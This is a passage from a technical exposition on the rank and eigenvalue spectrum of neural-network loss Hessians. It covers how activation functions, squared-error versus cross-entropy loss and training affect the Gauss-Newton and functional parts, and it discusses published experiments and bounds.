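F(x) = Σᵢ a_i σ(z_i).

For squared error, with E for the average over the training samples, differentiating gives these blocks:

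| Pair of weights | Block of H_o | Block of H_f |
|---|---|---|
| w_i and w_j | (a_iᵀa_j)·E[σ′(z_i)σ′(z_j)xxᵀ] | E[(δᵀa_i)σ″(z_i)xxᵀ] if i = j, otherwise 0 |
| w_i and a_j | E[σ′(z_i)σ(z_j)x]a_iᵀ | E[σ′(z_i)xδᵀ] if i = j, otherwise 0 |
| a_i and a_j | E[σ(z_i)σ(z_j)]·I_K | 0 |

The second derivative σ″ appears only in H_f, in the block that pairs a neuron's incoming weights with each other. Approximating the Hessian by H_o alone therefore omits every σ″ term. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) calls H_f the "Nonlinear Modeling Error" and notes that this approximation is common, for example in second-order optimizers.

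The activations differ in where their second derivative is non-zero:

| Activation | σ′(1) | σ″(1) | σ′(−1) | σ″(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ELU | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| tanh | 0.42 | −0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

No block of H_f pairs two different neurons, so H_f splits into M separate matrices, each with d + K rows. In a linear network these matrices are identical, so each eigenvalue of H_f has M copies. With ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the kink. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, a pre-activation lands exactly on the kink with probability zero, so the diagonal blocks of H_f vanish on almost every finite sample. This leaves neuron i with the matrix E[σ′(z_i)δxᵀ], to which only the samples that activate the neuron contribute. The neuron's eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of this matrix. Different samples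 activate different neurons, so the M copies of each eigenvalue separate. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann observed this in their plots, where the non-linear spectrum passes through the staircase of the linear one.

Using ReLU instead of a linear activation hardly changes the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H_f. Each hidden neuron contributes at most 2K, so a 64–30–10 network has at most 30·20 = 600. The formula for linear networks also gives 600.

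With tanh or ELU, the first layer's diagonal block is no longer zero. It contains a 64 × 64 matrix for each neuron, which usually has full rank, so all 74 of the neuron's eigenvalues can be non-zero. H_f can therefore have 2,220 non-zero eigenvalues instead of 600. The eigenvalues are also no longer symmetric about zero. In the two-weight network with weights 1 and 2 and target 1, H_f had eigenvalues 1 and −1. Applying tanh to the hidden neuron changes them to about 0.07 and −0.74.

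The diagonal blocks of H_f are also zero in deeper ReLU networks, so each layer's diagonal block of the loss Hessian equals the corresponding block of H_o, as *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out.

With one hidden layer this leads to a simple limit on how far H_f can move the largest eigenvalue. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves that, for a ReLU network under squared error,

|λ_max(H_L) − λ_max(H_o)| ≤ E[|δ|·|x|].

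Along a direction of length one, the curvature from H_f is at most the average of |δ||x|, because it is at most 2|ΔW₁||ΔW₂| times that average and 2|ΔW₁||ΔW₂| ≤ |ΔW₁|² + |ΔW₂|² = 1. This limit does not depend on the number of neurons. In the two-weight network the limit is 1, and the actual difference was 0.85. In the same paper, the two eigenvalues stayed close for most of a training run on a network that subtracts a constant from each hidden activation.

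### The curvature at ReLU's kink

The diagonal blocks vanish only when the loss is averaged over a finite sample. Averaging over a whole distribution turns the kinks of individual samples into smooth curvature, as in Arjevani's example of ReLU(x − w).

*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) calculates how much. Let p be the probability density of a neuron's pre-activation, and let a training step shift the pre-activation by a small amount t. A linear approximation to ReLU is exact for every sample that stays on the same side of the kink. A share of about t·p(0) of the samples crosses it, and for those the approximation is wrong by t/2 on average. The mean error is therefore

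½t²·p(0),

the same as for a smooth function with second derivative p(0).

For the expected loss, the diagonal block of H_f for neuron i is thus not zero. It equals the density of z_i at zero times the average of (δᵀa_i)xxᵀ over inputs with z_i = 0. This term has the same form as the one σ″ produces for tanh. The limit of 600 non-zero eigenvalues for H_f therefore holds on a training set but need not hold for the expected loss.

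The computed Hessian is still correct for the training loss, but only over a short distance. With 200 samples and a standard normal pre-activation, the density at zero, p(0), is about 0.4, so roughly one sample crosses the kink each time the pre-activation shifts by 0.0125. If a step shifts the pre-activation by much more than that, the computed Hessian leaves out some of the curvature along the step.

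Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that rounds off its kink, restores the missing term. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* shows that the average is then correct to second order for any rounding width τ. However, a small τ is hard to use with few samples. The second derivative at the centre is 1/(4τ), and at τ = 0.01 only about three of 200 samples would lie within 0.02 of the centre, where they would supply most of the term.

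ELU avoids this problem because its slope is 1 on both sides of zero, so it has no kink. Its second derivative does jump there, but only from 1 to 0.

### One guaranteed zero for each ReLU neuron

H_o contains only first derivatives, so the kink does not affect it. For one hidden layer, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann prove an upper bound on the rank of H_o. Their proof uses the identity σ(z) = σ′(z)z, which holds for ReLU because both sides equal z for an active neuron and zero for an inactive one. It also holds for Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

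Changing the weights of neuron i then changes the output by

σ′(z_i)·(a_iΔw_iᵀ + Δa_iw_iᵀ)x.

The matrix in brackets is ΔP for a linear network with a single hidden neuron. By the formula q(r + K − q) with q = 1, it can vary in only r + K − 1 independent ways, although the neuron has r + K weights (after dropping any redundant inputs). The effect of all the weights is the sum of the effects of the M neurons, so

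rank(H_o) ≤ M(r + K − 1).

A "dead" neuron, one that no sample activates, contributes nothing and can be left out of M.

The published theorem also assumes that the inputs activating each neuron span all r dimensions. This usually holds with more than 2d samples, because a typical neuron is active on about half of them. Under this assumption, the count for each neuron is exactly r + K − 1, but the upper bound holds without it. Since the bound does not depend on the number of samples, it also applies to the expected loss.

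For the 64–30–10 network, the bound is 30·73 = 2,190 out of 2,220, far above the 640 that the linear formula gives. The bound's authors call it pessimistic, but it is useful because it proves that some eigenvalues are exactly zero, however much data there is.

The 30 guaranteed zero eigenvalues come from rescaling the ReLU neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. Each neuron therefore has one direction, Δw_i = w_i and Δa_i = −a_i, along which the function stays the same. Tanh and ELU neurons can't be rescaled this way. Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the function, but this is a discrete change, like swapping two neurons, so it produces no zero eigenvalue.

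Like the symmetries of linear networks, rescaling gives zero eigenvalues of H_o at any weights but guarantees them for H_L only where the gradient is zero. If g_w and g_a are the gradients for the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, differentiating the rescaling identity gives

H_L(w_i, −a_i) = (−g_w, g_a).

In the two-weight network the gradient was (2, 1), and multiplying H_L = [4 3; 3 1] by (1, −2) does give (−2, 1).

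Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann found in experiments that, in networks with several hidden layers, H_o has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden neuron, in addition to the M₁(d − r) zeros from redundant inputs. Rescaling also explains these additional zeros. Arjevani proves that, in ReLU networks with two hidden layers of h neurons each, the rescaling directions give 2h zero eigenvalues of H_o at almost all weights, for any data and either loss. The 64–30–20–10 network has 50 such directions, so at most 2,670 of the 2,720 eigenvalues are non-zero.

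*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) also treats the network as a sum of single neurons, and uses this to bound the condition number of H_o, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue. It compares the bounds with measurements on a Leaky ReLU network with 500 whitened MNIST images.

### How many pieces the data reach

The bound M(r + K − 1) would be of little interest if real counts always stayed near the linear prediction, but a very small network can already reach its maximum. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) studies the largest rank that the Jacobian of the outputs can have at given weights, over all finite sets of inputs. For squared error, this is also the largest possible rank of H_o at those weights. One of its examples has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with biases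 and a ReLU on the output as well:

F(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1).

The network has seven parameters. Each of the two hidden neurons allows one rescaling, so the rank is at most 5, and it equals 5 at these weights. A linear network of the same shape computes Px + b, which depends on only two numbers, so the linear formula gives a rank of 2.

The rank of H_o here depends on how the samples are spread over the function's three straight pieces, which meet at x = 2.5 and x = 4. If all the samples lie on one piece, each hidden neuron acts as a linear function or a constant, and the rank is at most 2, as in the linear network. The rank can reach 4 with samples on two pieces and 5 with samples on all three. In general, a weight change affects the outputs for all samples that activate the same set of neurons through the same ΔP, as in a linear network. Additional eigenvalues can appear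 only when the samples activate different sets.

Arjevani describes a ReLU network in which one layer can become linear, giving the Hessian zero eigenvalues like those of a linear network. The network has d inputs, two hidden layers of d ReLU neurons, biases and one output, and the loss is the expected squared error on Gaussian inputs. The second hidden layer is linear in the region where all its weights and biases are positive. Almost everywhere in that region, even away from critical points, the loss Hessian has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues that don't come from rescaling. For d = 10, that is at least 90 of the 231 eigenvalues.

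The zero eigenvalues appear because the first layer's activations are never negative, so positive weights and biases keep every neuron in the second layer active. That layer then computes a linear function of its inputs, and many changes to its weights cancel out in the output. The zeros disappear with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU but slightly curved even for positive inputs.

### The 2021 experiments

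Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann tested how well the linear formulas describe non-linear networks. They computed the full Hessian for ReLU, ELU and tanh with 200 MNIST images, first for hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons and then for hidden layers of 50, 40 and 30. The images had 64 pixels for the smaller network and 49 for the larger one. The table gives the linear predictions under squared error with ten outputs, on the assumption that the images vary in every pixel dimension:

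| Network | Parameters | H_o | H_f | H_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64–30–20–10 | 2,720 | 640 | 900 | 1,440 |
| 49–50–40–30–10 | 5,950 | 490 | 2,200 | 2,590 |

For the smaller network, they plotted the sorted eigenvalues of each matrix over those of a linear network of the same shape and marked the predicted cut-off. An enlarged view of the tanh plot near the cut-off shows the many tiny eigenvalues that make an exact count too high, but the flat part of the spectrum begins about where the linear formula predicts. The ReLU and ELU plots also show a flat part of roughly the predicted size for all three matrices.

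The researchers then measured how much of the Hessian is lost by dropping the small eigenvalues. They kept the k eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, rebuilt the matrix from them and their eigenvectors, and compared it with the original. The relative difference, called the reconstruction error, is 100% when k is zero and falls as k grows. For the loss Hessian of the smaller ReLU network, the error was 0.002% when k equaled the linear prediction. For ELU, tanh and the larger network, the researchers report that keeping the predicted number of eigenvalues preserves almost the entire structure of the Hessian.

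### What a small error shows

These results show that the eigenvalues beyond the cut-off contribute very little to the matrix. They are weaker evidence of how many eigenvalues are non-zero. Suppose we measure the error in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the 1,280 omitted eigenvalues were all the same size, an error of 0.002% would make each about half a millionth of the norm of the whole matrix, which is still billions of times the rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic.

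A small error also does not show that the spectrum has a gap or bend at the cut-off. If each of 2,720 eigenvalues were 1% smaller than the one before, the spectrum would have no gap or bend anywhere, but keeping the largest 1,440 would leave an error of 0.99^1440, or about 0.00005%, which is smaller than the measured error. Keeping about 1,080 would leave an error of 0.002%.

The numerical rank has a similar weakness, because it depends on the threshold. In the imaginary spectrum, about 690 eigenvalues exceed a thousandth of the largest, 1,375 exceed a millionth and 2,060 exceed a billionth. Choosing the right threshold could make the numerical rank match almost any prediction, and Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann ask only for "a reasonable threshold". The plotted spectra, which flatten near the predicted cut-off, are therefore better evidence. A stronger test would report the numerical rank over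 a wide range of thresholds and check whether it stays the same.

The number of samples also limits the rank of H_o. For a linear network, 200 images are enough to reach the full count. With an activation function, the rank can keep growing with the sample size until it reaches a limit such as 2,670. With 200 samples and ten outputs, it cannot exceed NK = 2,000, so whatever the activation, at least 720 of the 2,720 eigenvalues of H_o are zero, and at least 3,950 of 5,950 in the larger network. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann rightly call such bounds too coarse to predict where the small eigenvalues begin. The experiments do not show how the small eigenvalues would change if thousands of images activated many more sets of neurons.

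### Why the additional eigenvalues may be small

No one has proved why the linear formulas work as well as they do. For tanh, part of the reason is probably that tanh(z) is close to z when z is small, so a network with small weights is nearly linear. The additional eigenvalues should then grow with the weights.

Take f = a·tanh(wx) with two samples, x = 1 and x = 2. Without the tanh, f = awx, and one of the two eigenvalues of H_o is zero.

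| Weights | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = w = 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.0000008 | about 62,000 |
| a = w = 1 | 0.83 | 0.027 | about 31 |

With a threshold of one thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, the numerical rank is 1 for the small weights, as the linear formula predicts, and 2 for the large ones. The formula may therefore work for tanh only when the initial weights are small, as they usually are. The same could be true of ELU, which is also nearly linear close to zero.

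This explanation fails for ReLU. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every neuron active on the same samples and multiplies all of H_o by a constant. This does not change the relative sizes of its eigenvalues, so small weights cannot explain why some of them are small. The data may explain it instead. Pixel values are never negative, so all images share a large common component unless one subtracts the mean. Many neurons may then be active on nearly all images or on hardly any, which would make the network almost linear on this dataset. If so, the linear formulas should do worse on centred inputs, or on data that activate more varied sets of neurons. The published tests of ELU and tanh use only MNIST, so they cannot show whether the data are responsible.

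The closest thing to a replication is *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, which shares an author with the 2021 paper. It measured ranks in ReLU convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under squared error while varying the filter size. Its upper bounds for H_o and H_f matched the measured ranks exactly, and the sum of the two bounds was slightly higher than the rank of H_L. The exact match for H_o is surprising because ReLU can produce more non-zero eigenvalues than a linear network has, and the match may depend on the threshold used to count them. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments on fully connected networks.

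## What the loss function and the stage of training change

The rank formulas so far are for squared error, and the counts for H_f and H_L describe a network at random initialization. The loss function enters H_o through B (its second derivatives with respect to the outputs) and H_f through the residual δ. Switching to cross entropy lowers the counts a little. Training has a larger effect because it shrinks the residuals and, under cross entropy, B as well.

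### The curvature of the loss in the outputs

For squared error, B is the identity, whatever the network predicts. For cross entropy, B is diag(π) − ππᵀ, and the curvature along u is the variance of u_c under the probabilities π_c. Since softmax probabilities are never zero, this variance is zero only if all the u_c are equal. With K classes, B therefore has one zero eigenvalue, along (1, …, 1), and rank K − 1. If all classes are equally likely, the other eigenvalues are all 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes.

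Under cross entropy, no eigenvalue of B can exceed 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of the entries of a unit eigenvector. Those entries differ by at most √2, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. So at the same weights, each eigenvalue of H_o under cross entropy is at most half the corresponding one under squared error.

### From K to K − 1

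Adding the same number to all ten outputs does not change the softmax, so the loss depends only on nine differences, such as each of the first nine outputs minus the tenth. If the network is linear, these differences are the outputs of another linear network, whose last matrix has nine rows. The residual π − y also sums to zero over the classes, so the rank s of Ω is at most nine. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann therefore replace every K in the rank formulas with K − 1.

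For the 64–30–20–10 network, q becomes 9, and the formulas give

rank(H_o) = 9·(64 + 9 − 9) = 576,

rank(H_f) = 2·9·50 + 2·9·9 − 3·9² = 819,

rank(H_L) = 2·9·50 − 3·9² + 9·(64 + 9) = 1,314.

The table compares the two losses for this network, the one with a bottleneck, and one with only two outputs.

| Network | Loss | H_o | H_f | H_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64–30–20–10 | squared error | 640 | 900 | 1,440 |
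| 64–30–20–10 | cross entropy | 576 | 819 | 1,314 |
| 64–30–5–10 | squared error | 345 | 375 | 645 |
| 64–30–5–10 | cross entropy | 340 | 365 | 640 |
| 64–30–20–2 | squared error | 128 | 196 | 320 |
| 64–30–20–2 | cross entropy | 64 | 99 | 162 |

The counts barely change with the bottleneck, where q stays at 5, but roughly halve with two classes, where q falls from 2 to 1.

In the first network, cross entropy adds 126 zero eigenvalues to H_L. Twenty of them come from the last hidden layer, where each of the 20 neurons has ten outgoing weights. Adding the same number to all ten of a neuron's outgoing weights shifts all ten outputs by the same amount, which leaves the loss unchanged. This is true at any weights and with any activation function, so these 20 directions give zero eigenvalues of H_L even where the gradient is not zero. The rescaling of ReLU neurons does not guarantee zero eigenvalues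 there.

### Tests with other losses

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann repeated their tests of linear networks on the three image datasets with cross entropy, and the corrected formulas matched every measured rank exactly. One can also prove the correction for H_o, because a direction still has zero curvature only if it leaves the nine differences unchanged on every sample, even though B now differs from sample to sample. For H_L, the equality has been observed but not proved, as was the case under squared error.

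They also tried the log-cosh loss, Σ_c log cosh(F_c − y_c), which is close to squared error for small errors and grows only linearly for large ones. Its B is diagonal with entries 1 − tanh²(F_c − y_c), which equal 1, 0.42 and 0.01 for errors of 0, 1 and 3. Since no entry is zero, B has full rank and K is unchanged in the formulas. The original formulas again matched exactly on all three datasets.

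Repeating the ReLU, ELU and tanh tests on the 64–30–20–10 network with cross entropy gave spectra much like those under squared error. The small eigenvalues began near the corrected predictions, and keeping the predicted number of eigenvalues reproduced the Hessian well. As before, a small reconstruction error does not show that the spectrum has a gap.

This evidence is also less independent of the squared-error tests than it looks. In an untrained network with small outputs, every probability is close to 0.1, so B is nearly the same for all samples, and H_o is close to a tenth of its squared-error value after the common shift of the outputs is removed. Tests at initialization are therefore weak evidence of how well the formulas work after training, when some predictions are confident and others are not.

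### Whether the weight matrices keep their rank

The lemma by which Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann show that the weight matrices of a linear network keep their full rank during training has three assumptions:

- All the weight matrices are square and of the same size.
- The layers start balanced, so W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}.
- The inputs in each class average to zero.

The proof follows the determinant of each matrix over time and finds that

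det W_l(t) = det W_l(0)·exp(−∫₀ᵗ b(s) ds),

where b(s) is finite. An exponential never reaches zero, so a matrix that starts invertible stays invertible for any finite time.

The assumption about class averages is strong because it makes the average of yxᵀ zero, so the best linear prediction is zero for every input and training only shrinks the network's outputs. The lemma does not need this assumption. Balance makes W_l⁻¹W_{l+1}ᵀ an orthogonal matrix, which limits how fast the logarithm of the determinant can change. The limit depends only on Ω and the other weights, and these stay bounded over any finite time. In the researchers' experiments, the ranks also persisted without centred classes.

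Balance matters because a weight matrix in an unbalanced network can lose rank during training. In the two-weight network with w₁ = −0.1, w₂ = 2 and a target of 1, the output is −0.2, which is too low, so gradient descent raises w₁ through zero to a positive value. W₁ has rank zero at the moment w₁ crosses zero. The drop lasts only an instant, and a run with steps of ordinary size would almost never land on it exactly. Even if it did, the upper bounds on the Hessian's rank would still hold.

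### As the residuals shrink

Under squared error, H_L approaches H_o as the residuals shrink, so the count for the 64–30–20–10 network should fall from 1,440 to 640. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann observed this kind of fall in a linear network with three hidden layers, trained for 2,000 epochs. The inputs were Gaussian and the targets came from another linear map, so a perfect fit was possible. The count for H_o never changed. The count for H_L stayed at its initial value until the loss reached about 10⁻³⁰, then fell as the eigenvalues of H_f became too small to count, one after another. By the end of training, H_L and H_o had the same count.

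The figure of 10⁻³⁰ comes more from computer arithmetic than from the network. A loss of 10⁻³⁰ means residuals of about 10⁻¹⁵, and eigenvalues of H_f that small are lost in the rounding error of 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic the rank would start to fall at a loss of about 10⁻¹⁴, and in exact arithmetic it usually wouldn't fall in finite time. In practice H_f stops mattering much earlier. At a loss of 10⁻⁶ its eigenvalues are roughly a thousandth of their size at a loss of 1, although they all still count toward the rank.

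The same researchers trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 25, 20 and 15 neurons on a subset of MNIST. The weight matrices stayed at full rank, and the rank of H_L again fell toward that of H_o.

The size of H_f depends more on a good fit in a ReLU network than in a linear one. In a linear network, H_f is zero at the least-squares solution, even if residuals remain. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a zero gradient only requires that neuron i's matrix in H_f, E[σ′(z_i)xδᵀ], give zero when multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weights a_i. The matrix itself can be nonzero at a minimum that does not fit the data.

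To track how closely H_L approaches H_o, one can divide the Frobenius norm of H_f by that of H_o. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026) defines a similar ratio, the GN-Gap, but uses second derivatives with respect to the layers' activations instead of the weights. In a fully connected ReLU network, the GN-Gap is zero everywhere away from the kinks, even at initialization, when H_f is far from zero. A GN-Gap of zero is therefore not evidence that H_L equals H_o.

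### Confident predictions flatten both parts

Under cross entropy H_o shrinks too. With two classes, the only non-zero eigenvalue of B is

2π(1 − π),

where π is the probability of either class. It is 0.5 at π = 0.5, 0.18 at π = 0.9 and about 0.02 at π = 0.99. With ten classes, suppose one has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. B still has nine non-zero eigenvalues, but one is 0.011 and the other eight are 0.0011, whereas all nine were 0.1 when the classes were equally likely.

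B does not depend on the label, so a confident mistake contributes as little to H_o as a confident correct answer. But the mistake has a large residual, so it can contribute a lot to H_f.

For correct answers the residual is also proportional to 1 − π, so H_f and H_o shrink together, and it isn't obvious that H_L still approaches H_o. To check this in the two-weight network, let z = w₂w₁ be the log-odds of the correct class, and let the two weights be equal. The non-zero eigenvalue of H_o is then 2π(1 − π)z, and the eigenvalues of H_f are ±(1 − π).

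| π | Loss | H_o | H_f | H_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.40 and 0 | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.091 and 0 | 0.010 and −0.010 | 0.081 and 0.010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.00184 and 0 | 0.0001 and −0.0001 | 0.00174 and 0.0001 |

The largest eigenvalue of H_f falls from 25% of the largest eigenvalue of H_o to 11% and then 5%. So H_L approaches H_o in relative terms, but slowly, because the ratio is 1/(2πz) and z grows only with the logarithm of 1/loss. Under squared error, the same network with equal weights, a target of 1 and a loss of 0.0001 would have a ratio of about 0.7%.

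With a fixed threshold of 0.001, two eigenvalues of H_L count as non-zero in the second row and only one in the third, mostly because the whole matrix has shrunk. After training with cross entropy, a threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue is safer.

The largest eigenvalue can rise before it falls. If both weights grow from zero, the eigenvalue of H_o rises from 0 to about 0.45, near π = 0.82, and then falls. Until that point, the growing weights increase the output's sensitivity faster than the growing confidence reduces B.

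### An upper bound on the largest eigenvalue

For smooth activations there is no exact formula for the largest eigenvalue, but there is an upper bound that doesn't require computing any eigenvalues. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, apply a result from 1980:

λ_max(H_L) ≤ μ + √(p − 1)·σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all p eigenvalues. The mean is the sum of the diagonal of H_L divided by p, and the mean of the squared eigenvalues is the sum of the squared entries of H_L divided by p. For networks with one hidden layer and two classes, Omae and colleagues write out both sums in terms of the weights, the activations and the inner products between pairs of samples. Their formulas cover sigmoid, tanh, softplus and GELU.

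The test of the bound used a network with two inputs, three sigmoid neurons and 13 parameters, including biases. The data were 50 points from two overlapping Gaussians. Gradient descent from 500 random starts led to 353 distinct critical points. On a scatter plot, the bound lay close to the true largest eigenvalue at these points, but the paper gives no typical ratio between the two.

The small size of the network guarantees part of this agreement. The bound is exact when only one eigenvalue is non-zero and that eigenvalue is positive. At a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, the bound can be too high by a factor of at most (1 + √p)/2. That factor is 2.3 for 13 parameters and about 27 for 2,720. With ten equal outliers and 2,710 zeros, the bound would be 3.2 times too high. For a trained ten-class network, it would therefore probably give only the right order of magnitude.

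At the 353 critical points, the bound also tended to rise with the size of the output weights, which suggests that large output weights make the curvature large. It had no clear relation to the first-layer weights. Omae and colleagues also conclude that more training samples raise the bound, but this is because they add up the losses of the samples. The effect disappears if one averages the losses, as here.

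They also prove that the bound goes to zero as the residuals vanish. The whole loss Hessian then goes to zero, whereas under squared error H_o would remain. Their proof treats the weights as bounded, although the weights must grow for the residuals to vanish. The conclusion still holds in ordinary cases because π(1 − π) falls exponentially with z, much faster than the weights grow. A network can therefore have an almost flat loss simply because it is very confident on its training data, so the researchers warn against explaining generalization by flatness alone.

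### Zero curvature and constant loss

At a minimum, the loss can rise even when the weights move in a direction with a zero eigenvalue. For example, the function w⁴ has zero second derivative at w = 0 but rises on both sides.

In the two-weight network, for example, H_L has a zero eigenvalue along (1, −2) when the weights are 1 and 2 and the target is 2. The output along that line is 2 − 2t², as before, so the loss rises as 2t⁴. The loss does stay at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 2, but the straight line is only tangent to this curve at (1, 2).

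If the target is instead 0 and both weights are zero, the output is correct and H_L is the zero matrix, so both of its eigenvalues are zero. Changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero. Raising both weights to t gives a loss of ½t⁴, and this time no path leaving in that direction, straight or curved, keeps the loss at zero. The Hessian can't be used to distinguish these directions because the curvature is zero in all of them.

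### What the rank says about the volume of low loss

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, measures this freedom by volume. Near a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss exceeds its lowest value by less than ε shrinks as ε^κ when ε goes to zero, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent κ is called the learning coefficient. A direction in which the loss rises as w² adds ½ to κ, a direction in which it rises as w⁴ adds ¼, and a direction in which it is constant adds nothing. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* presents κ as the right measure of a network's effective dimension, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate it that scales to larger networks.

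If R is the rank of H_L at the minimum, then

R/2 ≤ κ ≤ R/2 + (p − R)/4.

The lower bound was already known, and *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024) proves the upper one. Close to the minimum, higher-order terms cannot cancel the quadratic rise in the R curved directions, so these directions contribute at least R/2 to the learning coefficient. In each remaining direction, the leading term must have an even power, because an odd power would let the loss fall below its minimum. That power is at least four, so each of these directions adds at most ¼.

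For the 64–30–20–10 network at a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian's rank R is 640, so the learning coefficient κ lies between 320 and 840. If the network is linear and the target matrix has full rank, κ is 320, because every zero eigenvalue then belongs to a path along which the loss is constant. For the two-weight network with target 0, κ equals its upper bound at the origin, where R is 0, the bounds are 0 and ½, and κ is ½. At weights 1 and 0, R is 1 but κ is still ½, so the rank can change from one minimum to another while the learning coefficient stays the same.

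2κ is a better candidate for the number of effective parameters than the rank used earlier, which is only a lower limit on 2κ. When most eigenvalues are zero, as they are here, the upper limit is far above the rank, so the two limits don't determine 2κ closely. They also apply only if the loss has a minimum. Under cross entropy without weight decay, there may be no minimum, because a network that classifies every training sample correctly can usually lower its loss further by enlarging its weights.

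### Following the flat directions

One can also test how far the flat directions extend by moving along them. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) do this in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They start from a trained network and use its outputs as the targets for a squared-error loss. The residuals are zero at the start, so the Hessian of this loss is exactly H_o there. They treat an eigenvalue as zero if its ratio to the largest one is below a threshold, which they set between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment.

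Each iteration takes a small step in a direction with near-zero curvature, then a few steps of gradient descent to undo any change in the outputs. The correction is necessary because higher-order terms can still raise the loss, as in the example where it rose as 2t⁴. When the corrected loss is still too high, Huang and colleagues recompute the flat directions at the new weights, so the path can bend.

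They tried this on recurrent networks with 64 tanh neurons, which had to remember the latest non-zero input on each of three channels. The trained networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable states. After a long walk along flat directions, the task loss was still below 0.01, but the stable states had disappeared. The neurons' activity now kept drifting within eight separate regions, while the outputs stayed almost constant. Directions with near-zero eigenvalues can therefore be followed a long way at nearly constant loss, at least if one corrects the course along the way.

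The outputs stay the same only on the inputs used to compute the loss. When Huang and colleagues steered the walk to change the network's internal dynamics as much as possible, they reached a network that still solved the task but gradually lost its memories when it had to hold them for longer than usual.

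## Why the number of outliers follows the number of classes

The rank formulas give hundreds of non-zero eigenvalues for a ten-class network, but after training usually only about ten of them are much larger than the rest. These outliers come from H_o. Under cross entropy, one can calculate how they arise from the average gradient of each class, and the same calculation shows when there should be K outliers, K − 1 or some other number.

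### Counts in small networks

In 2016, Sagun and two co-authors conjectured that adding parameters without changing the data would only enlarge the bulk, and that changing the data without changing the network's size would only affect the outliers. Sagun and colleagues tested both conjectures the following year.

To vary the data, they drew inputs from K Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, one cluster for each class. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons and K outputs under cross entropy, and counted the large eigenvalues by the largest gap, the largest ratio and the elbow in the plot. These are the counts after full-batch gradient descent:

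| Classes | ReLU: gap | ReLU: ratio | ReLU: elbow | tanh: gap | tanh: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 | – | – |

For ReLU the counts follow the number of classes closely. The elbow counts are the most convincing, because a single threshold of 0.003 produced all five. But the counting rules differ from one another by one or two even where they work, so we can't tell from the table whether the number of outliers is K or K − 1. Training on small random batches gave counts that matched less well: 2, 14 and 15 for ten classes. For tanh the counts don't follow the number of classes. Each new cluster also came with a new output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of outliers depends on the clusters in the inputs or on the number of outputs.

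One experiment varied the number of parameters by training networks with one hidden layer of 10, 30, 50 or 70 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. The largest network has seven times as many parameters as the smallest (55,660 against 7,960). The number of large eigenvalues stayed about the same, and the small ones lay on nearly the same curve when plotted against their rank as a fraction of the total number of eigenvalues. The added neurons therefore increased the number of small eigenvalues roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

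Logistic regression is an even simpler example, because the model is linear in its weights and H_f is zero. The spectrum was a continuous bulk when the inputs came from one Gaussian cluster, but with two clusters it had one outlier at 454 and a bulk below about 0.5. The outlier more likely comes from the inputs than from the labels, because two separate clusters cannot both have a mean of zero. Sagun and colleagues attribute it to the labels, but the second derivative of the logistic loss is π(1 − π), which does not contain the label.

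### Gradients for labels a sample does not have

Sagun and colleagues suggested that samples from the same cluster have similar output gradients, which would make H_o close to a matrix of rank K. Papyan turned this idea into an exact decomposition.

Let e_k be the list of K numbers with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. If a sample's label were k, the gradient of its loss would be

g_k = Jᵀ(π − e_k).

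Weighting the outer products of these K gradients by the predicted probabilities gives

Σ_k π_k g_k g_kᵀ = Jᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)J,

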